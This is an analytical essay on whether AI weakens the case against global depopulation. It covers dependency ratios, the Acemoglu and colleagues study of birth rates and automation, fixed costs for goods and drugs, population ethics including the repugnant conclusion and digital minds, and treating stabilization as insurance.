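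Longer lives would raise the population without any change in births, but the gain would mostly be a one-time increase. If AI-driven medicine raised life expectancy from 73 to 110, the population would eventually be about 50% larger for any given number of births. At 1.6 children per two adults, the decline would cancel that gain in about 55 years. Longer lives might also let people have children later, which would slow the decline a little. With 40 years between generations instead of 30, the population would shrink by 0.56% a year rather than 0.74%, and it would keep shrinking unless people had more children or stopped dying.

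Even if AI caused births to recover, this would probably do little for research. Children born in 2050 would not be doing research until about 2080. By the time AI could bring back large families, the world would probably have little need for their children as researchers, because a machine that could bathe, feed and console a toddler unsupervised could also do much of the physical and unpredictable work in laboratories and hospital wards that AI cannot yet do.

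## Workers, ageing and customers: what people supply besides ideas

People are workers and customers as well as sources of ideas, so the AI objection has to account for their labor and their demand. Much of the public worry about low birth rates is about who will look after frail old people, and a machine that could feed and console a toddler could also do that work. Customers matter because some goods exist only if enough people want them.

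### How low birth rates raise the number of retirees per worker

Suppose everyone has children at 30, works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85. In a constant population every age group is the same size, so there are 20 years' worth of retirees for 45 years' worth of workers, or 44 retirees per 100 workers. When each generation is smaller than the one before, older age groups are larger than younger ones, so the ratio rises.

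| Children per two adults | Retirees per 100 workers | Under-20s per 100 workers | Total dependents per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 44 | 44 | 89 |
| 1.6 | 56 | 35 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 91 | 20 | 111 |

At 1.6 children per woman, the fall in the number of young people almost cancels the rise in retirees. If each worker produced the same as before, output per person would be about 1% lower than in a constant population. Ordinary productivity growth of 1% a year would make up that loss in little more than a year. At 1.0 children per woman, close to China's fertility rate today, output per person would be about 11% lower, and the same growth would take 11 years to make up the loss.

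These figures understate the strain on public budgets, because parents pay much of the cost of children, while taxes usually fund pensions. To give every retiree half a worker's wage, a government would have to tax wages at 22% in the constant population, 28% at 1.6 children and 45% at 1.0. At 1.6 children, working until 68 would bring the ratio back to 44 retirees per 100 workers, but at 1.0 people would have to work until 73.

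The table describes populations whose birth rates settled long ago. Countries where births fell quickly first go through a few harder decades, as unusually large generations retire. The UN projects that people aged 65 and over will make up 30–40% of the population in China, Japan and South Korea by 2050.

Optimists reply that robots and AI will do the work of the missing workers. Part of this reply can be tested, because birth rates have been falling for seventy years and employers have had that time to start replacing workers with machines.

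### Birth rates and output since 1950

In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) found no evidence of economic damage from low birth rates. They compared 107 countries and 722 US commuting zones, areas where most residents both live and work.

Prosperity can lower birth rates, so a simple comparison would confuse cause and effect. The team therefore compared birth rates in 1950 with economic growth from 1970 to 2020. Babies born in 1950 started work around 1970, and their parents could not have known which economies would later do unexpectedly well. The team also adjusted for each country's income and its numbers of younger and older workers in 1970.

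Countries with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 had, on average, about 26% higher GDP per working-age adult by 2020 than otherwise similar countries, or almost half a percentage point more growth a year. Mexico had 1.6 more births per 100 people than the United States in 1950, and by this estimate the difference explains about three quarters of the gap between their later growth rates. Across the commuting zones, one fewer birth per 100 people in 1940 was associated with about 16% more wage growth between 1960 and 2020.

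Countries with lower birth rates ended up with fewer workers, but their total GDP did not detectably fall. The margin of error runs from a fall of 22% to a rise of 30%, so a substantial loss is still possible. Splitting the fifty years into two halves gave a more precise estimate, in which total GDP was, if anything, higher where birth rates had been lower.

Their explanation is that a shortage of young workers makes labor-saving machines more profitable, so companies develop and install more of them. In their model, a 1% change in the number of young workers changes total output by

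*w* · (1 − *e*₁/*e*₂) percent.

Here *w* is young workers' share of income, *e*₁ measures how strongly automation reduces what an additional worker adds, and *e*₂ measures how quickly the returns to further automation diminish. If *w* is 0.6 and automation does not respond (*e*₁ = 0), losing 10% of young workers reduces output by 6%. If *e*₁ equals *e*₂, automation makes up the whole loss, and if *e*₁ is larger, output rises.

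In the model, losing workers can raise output because a labor shortage pushes companies closer to the right amount of automation. They automate too little to begin with, since whoever designs a machine captures only part of the benefit.

The sizes of the effects are roughly consistent with this account. Where the birth rate was one point lower, the working-age population is about 16% smaller fifty years later, which by itself would reduce output by nearly 10%, but productivity is about 15% higher. Countries with lower birth rates also export more high-tech goods and produce a larger share of patents in computing. The evidence from automation patents is weaker, and the productivity gains across American industries are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the mechanism is indirect.

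### What the critics make of it

In *Niedrige Geburtenrate hatte keinen Effekt auf das Wirtschaftswachstum*, Prettner, Kuhn and Ludwig (2026) assess the study for the Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comment for journalists. The three economists disagree about how convincing the historical evidence is, and they are unsure whether it applies to today's demographic changes. Prettner rates the methods very highly and finds it plausible that falling birth rates did not hold economies back. He says the central insight is not entirely new, since earlier studies had found other ways for societies to compensate, such as more people taking jobs and smaller generations getting a better education. Acemoglu and colleagues tested both channels and found that neither explains much of their result.

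Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, is less persuaded because the result for countries weakens as the team controls for more differences between them. With schooling, urbanization and region all included, the 26% gain over fifty years shrinks to about 4% and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. If measured differences account for so much of the gain, unmeasured ones, such as the quality of political institutions, may account for the rest.

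The wage result holds up better under the same treatment, falling from about 16% to 7% but remaining distinguishable from zero. Smith raises a different objection to it, that Americans move. If talented people left Gary, Indiana, for Boston after 1970 because the knowledge industries were there, wages would have risen faster in Boston whatever its birth rate had been in 1940. The team adjusted wages for education, but education accounts for only some of what makes a worker productive.

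These criticisms make it doubtful that low birth rates caused faster growth, but they are much weaker evidence that low birth rates slowed it, which the pessimists' argument requires. Smith cites several other studies that do link ageing or low fertility to weaker growth, though Acemoglu and colleagues reply that two of them depend heavily on the choice of sample or controls.

### Why a shrinking world could be different

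Most of the countries in the study with low birth rates in 1950 had growing populations. Birth rates in some countries have since fallen below one birth a year per 100 people, the study's unit of comparison, so they could not fall by another full unit. Japan's rate is now 0.6. Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, says that low birth rates also differ enormously in their effects. With 1.56 children per woman, about 40% of a population remains after a century, compared with only 3.5% with 0.75. MIT's summary of the study cites a projection that China's working-age population will fall from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100, and raises the question of whether robots can make up for that even in China, which uses more of them than any other country.

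Acemoglu and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of an older population from those of a smaller one, using deaths in the Second World War. Most of the soldiers who died were young men, so military deaths left the population older as well as smaller. Civilian deaths reduced the population without changing its age structure much. Across 31 countries, military deaths equal to 1% of the population were associated with about 9% higher GDP per person in 1985, and the same share of civilian deaths with nearly 4% lower GDP per person. The civilian estimate is imprecise and probably reflects more than population loss, because the countries that lost the most civilians were also invaded and had cities wrecked.

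If the distinction is right, the study's main result is harder to extend to depopulation. Once the birth rate settles at 1.6 children per woman, the ratio of old to young rises to a new level and stays there, while the population keeps shrinking. The shortage of young workers relative to old ones, which spurred automation, would therefore stop getting worse after a few generations, but the fall in numbers, which seems to have done harm, would continue.

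Comparing countries also can't show the effect of anything they all share, including the world's stock of knowledge. Between 1950 and 2020 the world's population roughly tripled, so a country with few births could still use ideas from everywhere else and sell to a growing world market. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their findings as inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth. That claim is too strong when applied to Jones's theory, which is about the world's population. Their study provides evidence about labor but doesn't test the argument about research.

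### What machines can do for an ageing society

The evidence that ageing leads companies to automate is firmer. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) find in *Demographics and Automation* that ageing countries adopt more industrial robots and invent more automation technology. They attribute this to a shortage of middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work in factories. Ageing alone accounts for 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption, according to MIT News. The effect comes from industries that both rely on middle-aged workers and have work that machines can do.

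That second condition has limited what robots can do so far, because an ageing society needs more nursing, which is much harder to automate than welding. But the resulting shortage of carers is limited. Suppose 5% of workers look after old people in a constant population, and machines never take over any of that work. Having more retirees per worker would raise that share to about 6% at 1.6 children per two adults and 10% at 1.0. Those extra carers would be easier to find if AI had taken over other jobs, including office work that industrial robots never did.

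Smith sees a tension in Acemoglu's views on this. In 2024 Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.53% to productivity over ten years, and he has often argued that automation pushes wages down. Automation that raised productivity so little could not make up for an ageing workforce. But he made that forecast before AI agents could complete tasks that take a skilled person hours, and it fits the evidence much less well now than it did then.

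Machines can do the work of people who retire, but that doesn't fund their pensions. If AI halved the share of national income that goes to wages, a pension system funded by a tax on wages would lose half its revenue, even if the economy were producing more than ever. Governments could tax profits instead, but that would require a policy decision.

With that proviso, AI weakens the labor argument against depopulation most easily. At 1.6 children per two adults, ordinary productivity growth can make up for the lost labor. Countries near 1.0 would need machines to do considerably more, but far less than machines would have to do in research for the AI objection to hold.

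### Why customers matter to one another

Smith doubts that scarce workers lead to more automation in general, because companies install robots to sell what the robots produce, and a smaller population has fewer buyers. Acemoglu's earlier work with Joshua Linn on drugs for the baby boomers found that larger markets attract more new medicines. The two findings are compatible, since a shortage of workers makes it more profitable to invent machines that replace them, while a shortage of customers makes it less profitable to invent new products.

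Spears and Geruso's argument about fixed costs is about those customers. In the Hear This Idea interview, Spears objected to the idea that other people leave everyone a smaller slice of the pie. He said that no baker will bake a whole pie for a single customer who wants one slice.

A bakery makes the arithmetic easy to see. Each customer has to pay

price = *F*/*N* + *c*,

where *F* is the cost of opening at all, *N* is the number of customers and *c* is the cost of serving one more. If opening costs $600 a day and each slice costs $1 to make, 300 customers can have their slice for $3. With 150 customers the price is $5. If nobody will pay more than that, the bakery closes when it loses one more customer, and 149 people who would gladly have paid $5 go without.

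Spears applies the same reasoning to bus routes, sewers and hospital departments. The household where he stays in India runs its own electric water filter, which costs far more than a share of a treatment plant would. He also thinks people pay high rents to live in cities partly because enough others there want the same restaurants and flights.

His point about cities suggests a way to limit the damage. A bakery needs enough customers nearby, but it doesn't matter how many people live on other continents. If the world's population halved and people gathered in half as many towns, each remaining town could keep its bakery and its buses. The people whose towns emptied would be harmed, perhaps severely, but those in the remaining towns would lose little. Gathering people together would not help producers who sell to the whole world, because it would not increase their total number of potential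 customers.

### A drug for one person in five million

Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop and treats a disease that affects one person in five million. For simplicity, we can assume that each patient needs one course of treatment, that the drug costs almost nothing to make, and that the developer has to recover its costs from the patients alive when the drug goes on sale.

| World population | Patients | Development cost per patient | Total cost at which each patient would still pay $625,000 |
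|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1,600 | $625,000 | $1 billion |
| 2 billion | 400 | $2.5 million | $250 million |
| 1 billion | 200 | $5 million | $125 million |

If the population fell from 8 billion to 1 billion, the cost of developing a drug would have to fall by 87.5% to compensate. At 1.6 children per two adults, the population decline would take about 280 years, so the cost would have to fall by only about 0.74% a year, the same rate as the population. AI could plausibly achieve this by designing better candidate drugs and discarding bad ones before anyone pays for a trial. If new drugs keep getting harder to find, though, AI would have to offset that trend as well.

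Higher incomes can also make up for having fewer customers. If incomes rose eightfold, 200 patients could afford $5 million each as easily as patients today could afford $625,000. At 1% growth a year, that would take about 210 years, and incomes would rise faster than the number of patients fell. But in Jones's model without AI, a population shrinking at this rate gets at most 71% richer, so the development cost would still have to fall to about $214 million for 200 patients to cover it.

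But much of the development cost is wages, which rise with incomes. Suppose the $1 billion pays for 5,000 years of skilled work at $200,000 a year. If everyone's income rises eightfold, including the developers' wages, the drug's cost rises to $8 billion. Each of the 200 patients then has to pay $40 million, which is as hard for them as $5 million would be today. Each patient's share of the work is 25 years, compared with about three in the larger world, and higher incomes change neither figure. Greater wealth helps only if developing a drug comes to need less human work. The offset therefore depends on AI reducing the work done in laboratories and clinics, and cheaper phones and furniture would not be enough.

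Insurance makes the loss look smaller, because patients rarely pay for such drugs alone. Spread over everyone, the $1 billion comes to 12.5 cents a person in a world of 8 billion and $1 in a world of 1 billion. Spears replies that people who escape one rare disease may get another. If 5,000 such diseases each needed a drug, the cost would be $625 a person in the larger world and $5,000 in the smaller one, or $12.50 and $100 a year over fifty years. A rich society could afford the higher amount, but it might decide that $5 million a patient was better spent on something else.

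A drug's development cost also has to be paid only once. Medicines invented while the world has 8 or 10 billion people will still work when it has 1 billion. But a hospital department or a bus route has to cover its fixed costs every year. Depopulation therefore threatens existing services and the development of new drugs, but not most of the drugs we already have.

### What still depends on the number of people

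AI weakens the fixed-cost argument most where the fixed cost is for thinking or writing. Sales of a textbook in a language with 10,000 speakers would hardly cover a human translator's fee, but they might easily cover the cost of machine translation. A driverless minibus could serve a route whose fares don't cover a driver's wages. If machines cut the bakery's daily cost of opening from $600 to $200, it could keep its price at $5 with only 50 customers.

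Some needs depend on the number of people, however, and neither cheaper production nor higher incomes can change that. Clinical trials need patients, for example, and a patient who becomes eight times as rich is still only one case for the doctors or AI systems studying how the disease progresses. Other people are also part of what customers want from a football league, a choir or a lively street, and a recording or a machine would be a different product.

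AI may not replace the missing customers either, because Spears doubts that it would want what people want. A shop is more likely to sell sandwiches if two people want them than if only one does, and an AI system would not add to that demand.

He is probably right about sandwiches and insulin. But AI already creates enormous demand for chips and electricity, which people also use. A chip factory has one of the largest fixed costs in the world, and if data centers help pay for it, a smaller human population can still buy cheap computers. For food, medicine and companionship, people would still depend on other people wanting the same things, unless AI made the fixed costs so low that a few customers were enough to cover them.

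## The value of additional lives if AI does the innovating

Suppose AI supplies every new idea, does most of the work and makes goods so cheap that having fewer customers no longer matters. People in a shrinking world would then be as well off as people in a stable one, but there would be fewer of them. Spears and Geruso consider that a loss in itself because they believe that "good experiences in good lives count for something good," as Spears put it in Oppenheimer's *Making the Case for People* (2025). Ord (2014) had already argued in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?* that discussions of population often dwell on the costs of growth and ignore its benefits, including the intrinsic ones.

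*After the Spike* calls the principle More Good is Better. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Other things being equal, the world is better if it contains more good.
2. A good life is one of the goods that count.
3. Fewer good lives will be lived if the population keeps shrinking than if it stabilizes.

It follows that depopulation is worse than stabilization, other things being equal. None of the premises is about research, so all three could be true even if AI made every future discovery.

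The second premise is the controversial one. Many people care about the happiness of everyone who exists but doubt that it matters whether additional happy people exist. Spears and Geruso try to persuade them with a thought experiment. About fifty years ago the world had half as many people as it does now, and nobody complained that there were too few. They ask us to imagine that half the people we know and love had never existed. We would not miss them, because we would never have met them. But comparing that world with this one, we would surely be glad that they are here.

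The experiment shows that a lack of complaints proves little. But it relies on love for particular people who already exist, which nobody feels for a stranger who will never be born. The experiment can also be reversed. In a world of 16 billion you might have had twice as many friends, and you probably do not grieve for the missing ones. Defenders can answer that people in the half-sized world would not grieve either, so the absence of grief is not evidence for either side.

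Many people seem to accept the second premise intuitively. In the experiments described in *Population ethical intuitions*, participants judged it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, rather than neutral. One of the researchers, in *The Psychology of Population Ethics*, warns against basing policy on such answers, because most people have never thought about these questions and their judgments change with how the questions are worded.

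### How many lives are at stake

*With a Whimper* counts future lives in stick figures, a device Geruso and Spears borrow from the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Each figure stands for 10 billion future people. MacAskill printed 954 of them across five pages and explained that the full drawing would need five million figures, enough to represent a population of 10 billion over the next 500 million years. If the whole world settled at 1.66 children per woman, three figures would be enough. At 1.5 or below, the number rounds to two.

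Geruso and Spears point out that the two counts measure different things. MacAskill's describes what could happen if humanity overcame every obstacle, while theirs describes what follows from a birth rate. The difference between his five million figures and their three is therefore not an estimate of the lives lost to depopulation, because many other things could end humanity in 500 million years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists neglecting population dynamics among the errors that inflate estimates of what is at stake in preventing human extinction.

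A comparison over a few centuries is safer. On the path with 1.66 children per woman, births fall from about 140 million a year in 2022 to 20 million in 2350. If they fell at a steady percentage rate, about 26 billion fewer people would be born by 2350 than if births stayed at 140 million a year, which is roughly three times the number of people alive today. The projected gap is somewhat smaller because births decline more slowly at first.

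These figures assume that additional people don't shorten humanity's future. If dangerous inventions came only from human researchers, a larger population might reach them sooner, and the total number of people who ever live might end up the same. AI weakens this worry because once machines do the inventing, population size no longer determines when dangerous technology arrives, so additional lives add to that total.

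The chapter mentions the "billions of good lives" that will go unlived, but it sets population ethics aside and does not argue from the value of those lives. Geruso confirms in *Depopulation and Longtermism* that the book makes the ethical argument, while the chapter concentrates on material progress. The chapter's main case is therefore exposed to the AI objection in a way that the book's is not.

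### Good to create, but not a duty

Some people reject the second premise because they think that if creating a happy person is good, everyone must have a duty to have as many children as possible, which is absurd. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell calls this reasoning the “No Duty → No Good” fallacy in an essay of that name.

He compares having a child to donating a kidney. Saving a dialysis patient's life is clearly good, but nobody has a moral duty to give up a kidney, because that is too much to require of a person. Pregnancy is arguably more demanding than donation, even without counting the work of raising the child. So the absence of a duty to have children reflects the burden on parents and is no evidence about the value of the child's life.

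The political theorist Alex McLaughlin, whom Chappell had cited as an example of the fallacy, replied that he had never claimed there would be a duty to procreate. He worries that treating procreation as morally good subjects a private decision to moral judgment, and that such judgments have long helped to keep women subordinate. Chappell agrees that the decision should belong entirely to the individual, as with donating a kidney, but denies that past misuse of a claim makes it false. McLaughlin was unpersuaded because longtermists want their view to guide society's priorities, not only private reflection.

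Chappell and McLaughlin can both be right. Chappell's analogy shows that an act can have value even if no one has a duty to do it. McLaughlin worries about what governments and movements do once they believe additional lives have value, and an analogy cannot remove that worry. Most countries that want more kidney donors recruit volunteers rather than seize organs, but governments have a much worse record with reproduction. Spears says that the value of future lives is no reason to force anyone to become a parent, but might be a reason to make parenting easier for those who want it.

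### What the main ethical views imply

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Its main views differ on depopulation.

Suppose AI has made everyone rich, so that every future life scores 100 on some scale of lifetime wellbeing, where zero is a life no better than never existing. If the population shrinks, 30 billion more people will be born in total. If it stabilizes at 10 billion and people live to 100, about 100 million will be born each year, or 100 billion over the next thousand years. Suppose also that the 120 billion people born so far averaged 10, since most were poor and many died as children.

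| View | Depopulation | Stabilization | Is depopulation a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view (billions of people × score) | 3,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Total view, counting only wellbeing above 30 | 2,100 | 7,000 | Yes |
| Average view, future people only | 100 | 100 | No |
| Average view, everyone who ever lives | 28 | 51 | Yes |
| Strict person-affecting view | Nobody is worse off | Nobody is worse off | No |

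The total view holds that an outcome is better the greater the sum of wellbeing in it. Here depopulation forfeits 7,000 units. AI has made that loss larger by making future lives better, since the loss would have been 3,500 if those lives had scored only 50. On the variant in the second row, a life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds a higher threshold, often called a critical level. Critical levels can matter a great deal for poor populations, but lives in a world that AI has made rich should easily exceed most of them.

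On the average view, an outcome is better when wellbeing per person is higher. If only future people count, adding people who are as well off as everyone else makes no difference. But it is hard to see why people who have already lived should not count. Most human lives so far have been much harder than the ones AI might make possible, so if past lives are included, each additional good life raises the average for all of history.

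The average view also has the awkward implication that adding miserable people can make a population better. If everyone alive scored −100, adding people who scored −50 would raise the average. Participants in the *Population ethical intuitions* experiments judged such an addition preferable, but their preference for the population with the better total grew stronger when they were prompted to reflect.

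On a strict person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Never being born is not bad for anyone, because the person never exists. Everyone who lives in the example scores 100, so on this view depopulation does not make the outcome worse.

That view also removes much of the economists' case, with or without AI. A child conceived a month later would have been a different child, so a lasting change in birth rates soon changes who is born. By 2300 the stable world and the shrinking world would have almost no people in common. If people in the shrinking world were poorer, they could not complain that depopulation had harmed them, because without it they would not have existed. A critic who says that AI will keep the people of 2300 rich is therefore assuming that their living standards matter whoever they turn out to be, which is reasonable but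 is not a strict person-affecting view.

Less strict versions reach opposite conclusions about depopulation. If existing can be good for a person, as Spears suggests when he says he is glad to be alive, then additional good lives count and depopulation is a loss. Other philosophers hold that we have a reason not to create a bad life but no reason to create a good one. On this view, depopulation is an improvement even when AI has made nearly everyone happy, because fewer bad lives are created. If one life in a hundred is bad, the shrinking world contains 300 million bad lives and the stable one contains a billion.

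### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view is that it lets a larger population make up for a lower quality of life. Ten billion people who each score 100 add up to 1,000 in the table's units. Two trillion people who each score 1 add up to 2,000, so the second world is better on the total view. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the claim that for any population of at least ten billion with a very high quality of life, some far larger imaginable population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living.

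Many people treat this as proof that the total view is false. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021), 29 signatories, including Spears, Kuruc and Budolfson, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They agree on this for different reasons, and they do not endorse the total view.

Some philosophers distrust the intuition against the repugnant conclusion. People are bad at imagining trillions, they tend to picture themselves in the happier population, and they may mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. Others point out that the alternatives have similar problems. Even the average view, which is supposed to avoid the repugnant conclusion, can lead to it. If past lives had been bad on average, adding an enormous number of barely good lives could raise the all-time average more than adding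 a few excellent ones. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that according to formal proofs, nobody can avoid the conclusion without giving up at least one highly plausible principle. Parfit himself came to think that an implausible conclusion was not enough to justify rejecting a strong argument.

Other signatories observe that the populations in the repugnant conclusion may never be possible in practice. This point matters most here because the choice between stabilization and depopulation does not trade quality for quantity in the way Parfit imagined. In the example above, everyone scores 100 either way. Kuruc's figures suggest that the main cost of crowding, a smaller share of natural resources for each person, is about 3% of income in 2200.

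The total view causes Spears and Geruso a different problem, because it favors growth over stabilization. If 10 billion happy people are better than 2 billion, then 20 billion are better still, as long as their lives are as good. Yet they would accept a stable world of 4 billion. They can say that people need not agree on an ideal size to agree that endless decline is worse than leveling out, and stabilization does eventually produce more lives. With lives of 100 years, a stable population of 4 billion adds 40 billion births every thousand years, while a shrinking one adds 30 billion and then almost none. But someone who takes More Good is Better as the whole of ethics should want a larger population than Spears and Geruso ask for.

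### Suffering, animals and the people already here

More people means more suffering as well as more happiness. By one common count, about 280 million people live with depression and some 700,000 die by suicide each year. If the population doubled and the rates stayed the same, both numbers would double, as would the numbers of people in prison camps and war zones. Spears and Geruso's principle is about good lives, but a policy of having more people cannot add only those.

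The total view can take this into account by subtracting the bad lives. If one life in a hundred is bad and the other 99 each score 100, the bad life would have to score −9,900 to cancel out the rest, which is 99 times as bad as an ordinary life is good. Some people believe that the worst suffering is that bad, or that no amount of happiness can make up for it. On their view, a larger population is worse at almost any level of prosperity. That belief also implies that it would have been better if nobody had ever lived, which most people find at least as hard to accept as the repugnant conclusion.

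AI affects this objection only if it reduces the share of lives that go badly. Better treatments for depression and chronic pain would help, but greater wealth alone might not. It would do little for people who are miserable because their government is cruel.

The objection that additional people cause more animal suffering is harder to dismiss. Suppose a person eats ten chickens a year for eighty years and each chicken lives for six weeks. One human life then involves about 92 years of chicken life, much of it in crowded sheds. If a year of that life is as bad for a chicken as a year of the person's life is good, the chickens' suffering outweighs the person's happiness. If it is a tenth as bad, the suffering cancels about 12% of the happiness. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much a chicken can suffer, which nobody knows precisely.

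Spears cares about this too, and told Hear This Idea that people are far from doing what they could to reduce the harm each of them does to animals. As with pollution, he argues that societies should reduce the harm per person, not the number of people. The timing supports him, because the two population paths diverge mostly after 2100, and by then cheap cultivated meat might have replaced most animal farming. But the decline in pollution that he cites followed laws that people wanted for their own health. Animals cannot vote for laws to protect themselves, and people have usually eaten more meat as they became richer, so an AI boom could increase the harm per person before reducing it.

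Wild animals complicate the calculation further. More people usually means less habitat, and whether that is good depends on whether the animals that would have lived there would have had lives worth living. *Longtermism Animals and Depopulation*, an essay that counts the pleasure and suffering of animals as well as people, favors a moderate, stable, low population, which is still a form of stabilization.

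Another common objection is that people who already exist should come first. This is a good reason to treat a sick child before spending money on the birth rate of 2150, but it doesn't mean future people count for nothing. If an additional life counted for a tenth as much as an existing one, the 70 billion additional lives in the example would count as much as 7 billion existing lives. The objection is also somewhat weaker if AI has already met most people's material needs. It still applies fully to burdens that money cannot remove, since existing women would have to bear the additional children.

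Geruso and Spears respond to the objection in *With a Whimper* by doubting that a society unwilling to value the people who might live over the next hundred years, alongside its own grandchildren, would ever invest in people thousands of years away. They call this a squishy conjecture and offer no proof. The argument is aimed at longtermists and gives someone who cares mainly about the present no reason to value additional lives.

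### If artificial minds could live good lives

AI could still undermine the argument's third premise, that depopulation means fewer good lives. More Good is Better does not require the lives to be human, as Spears conceded on Hear This Idea.

His concession applies only to machines whose lives go well for them. The mathematical discoveries of recent months are almost no evidence that any machine enjoys doing research, though they are strong evidence that machines can do it.

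Some longtermists nevertheless argue that human birth rates will hardly affect how many people live in the long run, because most future people will be artificial. They have in mind digital minds such as simulated human beings living in virtual worlds. Their argument has four steps:

1. People will probably learn to create such minds. These longtermists put the chance at over 50% within a thousand years.
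2. The minds would be conscious and able to feel, which is enough for their wellbeing to matter.
3. They would vastly outnumber biological humans, because they would be cheap to copy, could live where bodies cannot and might never die.
4. Their number would not depend on how many biological humans there had been.

The first step allows for a long wait. If the chance that artificial people arrive within a thousand years is exactly 50%, and the annual chance is constant, the chance that they arrive within 300 years is only about 19%. By then the population could have fallen below 2 billion. AI that speeds up research is a good reason to expect the technology sooner than a constant annual chance implies. But a thousand-year probability is a guess about a technology that nobody knows how to build.

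Faster research may not help much with the second step. Most researchers who study consciousness believe that a machine could be conscious, and most theories allow for it, but that doesn't give us a way to test whether a particular machine is. A simulated person would presumably say that it was happy whether or not it felt anything. Even if it did have feelings, its life might not be good, particularly if its owner had created it to work.

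The last two steps are more plausible if we accept the first two. A digital population could grow extremely fast, limited by computing and energy. If it doubled every year, a society that started with a fifth as many minds as another would be only a little more than two years behind. The size of the human population beforehand would hardly matter, as long as the smaller society could build the technology at all.

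The argument then uses expected value, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. Even if artificial people have only a 10% chance of ever existing, futures that contain them might be so much larger that they make up most of the expected lives. If 10 trillion artificial people would live in those futures, a 10% chance gives 1 trillion expected lives, far more than the 70 billion-life difference between depopulation and stabilization over a thousand years.

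But if births have no effect on the number of artificial people, that trillion appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, leaving only the difference in human lives. The 90% chance that artificial people never exist alone contributes an expected loss of 63 billion lives. The trillion is relevant to whether people should work on something other than birth rates, but it doesn't change the size of the loss from depopulation.

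The loss would disappear only if artificial people replaced the missing humans. That could happen if energy or some other resource limited the total number of minds, so that each additional human left room for fewer artificial ones. A digital mind might need much less energy than a person for an equally good life. On the total view, replacing people with such minds would then be an improvement, and depopulation would help bring it about. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must explain why a human life should count for more than an equally happy artificial one.

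## Choosing what to do without knowing what AI will do

Predictions that AI will take over research could be wrong, so defenders of stabilization argue that nobody should rely on AI arriving in time and going well. On this view, societies should insure against depopulation even if they don't expect AI to fail, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

Insurance is worth buying if it pays out when the loss occurs and the premium is reasonable. Whether stabilizing the population meets those conditions depends on how valuable it would be in each future AI might bring, and on what else the money could buy.

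### Four ways AI could turn out

| What AI does | Value of stabilization for ideas | Value of the additional lives |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces researchers early and goes well | Almost none | Full, or higher because lives are better |
| Comes late, or does only part of research | Anywhere from a little to more than without AI | Full |
| Never does much research | Full | Full |
| Causes a catastrophe | None if everyone dies | Only the lives lived before the catastrophe |

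The last column applies to people who think an added good life makes the world better. For anyone else it is empty.

In the second scenario, if AI took over research in 2100, the stable population's productivity lead would stop growing once it reached about 3%. If AI instead remained a partial substitute forever, the lead after three centuries could be larger than it would be without AI.

People who give the hedging reply tend to conflate the fear that AI will disappoint with the fear that it will be dangerous. Stabilization helps only with the first. If AI kills everyone, higher birth rates beforehand won't lead to any later innovation. If a catastrophe left survivors, a larger population might leave more of them. But even an immediate jump to replacement fertility would make the population of 2100 only 17% larger, so few more people would survive a disaster this century. Someone who mainly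 fears dangerous AI should spend the premium on making AI safe.

### How much of the case survives

Let *p* be the probability that AI makes population size irrelevant to innovation, either by doing the research or by ending humanity. The case for a larger population as a source of new ideas then keeps 1 − *p* of its value.

The lives case weakens only in futures where births no longer affect how many good lives there are. That would happen if everyone died, if AI led birth rates to recover without any effort to raise them, or if artificial minds took the place of the people who were never born. Suppose a quarter of the futures that *p* covers are like this.

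| Share of its value that remains | *p* = 20% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas case | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Lives case | 95% | 88% | 78% |
| Both, if they started out equally important | 88% | 69% | 44% |

The quarter and the values of *p* are both invented for illustration. A different fraction would change the second row, but the ideas case would still weaken more than the lives case as confidence in AI grows. The arguments about workers and customers would fall between the two.

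Discounting the ideas case to a tenth turns the 10% productivity gain that Budolfson and colleagues estimate for 2200 into an expected gain of 1%, or about one year of progress at their model's pace. That could justify a cheap program but hardly an expensive one.

The right value of *p* also depends on the date. Most of the gain from additional researchers arrives after 2100, so *p* should be the chance that AI has taken over research by then, which is higher than the chance for 2050. Suppose that from 2030 onward there is a 10% chance in each decade that AI takes over research, if it has not done so already. The chance is then 52% by 2100 and 83% by 2200. So even a fairly skeptical person can have a *p* close to the table's last column for the largest gains, unless they think a few research tasks will always need people. In that case, more time would not raise their *p* very far.

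### Acting now or waiting

The insurance is not yet available. Spears told Pethokoukis that no one has a ready-made solution to low birth rates and that it is too early to recommend legislation. In Clearer Thinking's *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025), he notes that Denmark averages 1.5 children per two adults, Sweden and Norway 1.4 and Finland 1.3, all below the United States despite more generous support for parents. He sometimes asks people whether they would marry someone else for $3,000, roughly the size of a recent American child tax credit. Nobody has ever said yes, and he thinks it is about as hard to use money to change a decision as large as having a child.

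So governments cannot yet choose stabilization. They can choose how much to spend on learning how to achieve it.

Spears wants to use the six decades before the UN's projected population peak for that purpose, with climate science as his model. In the 1960s, leading scientists knew about global warming and President Lyndon Johnson mentioned it to Congress. A proposal to get rid of the internal combustion engine at once would have failed, and Spears thinks it would have set back the conversation. Decades of research and political work followed, and the world now has climate models, much better batteries and solar panels, and university departments devoted to sustainability. He would like to see the same kind of effort on birth rates, beginning with doctoral theses and academic careers.

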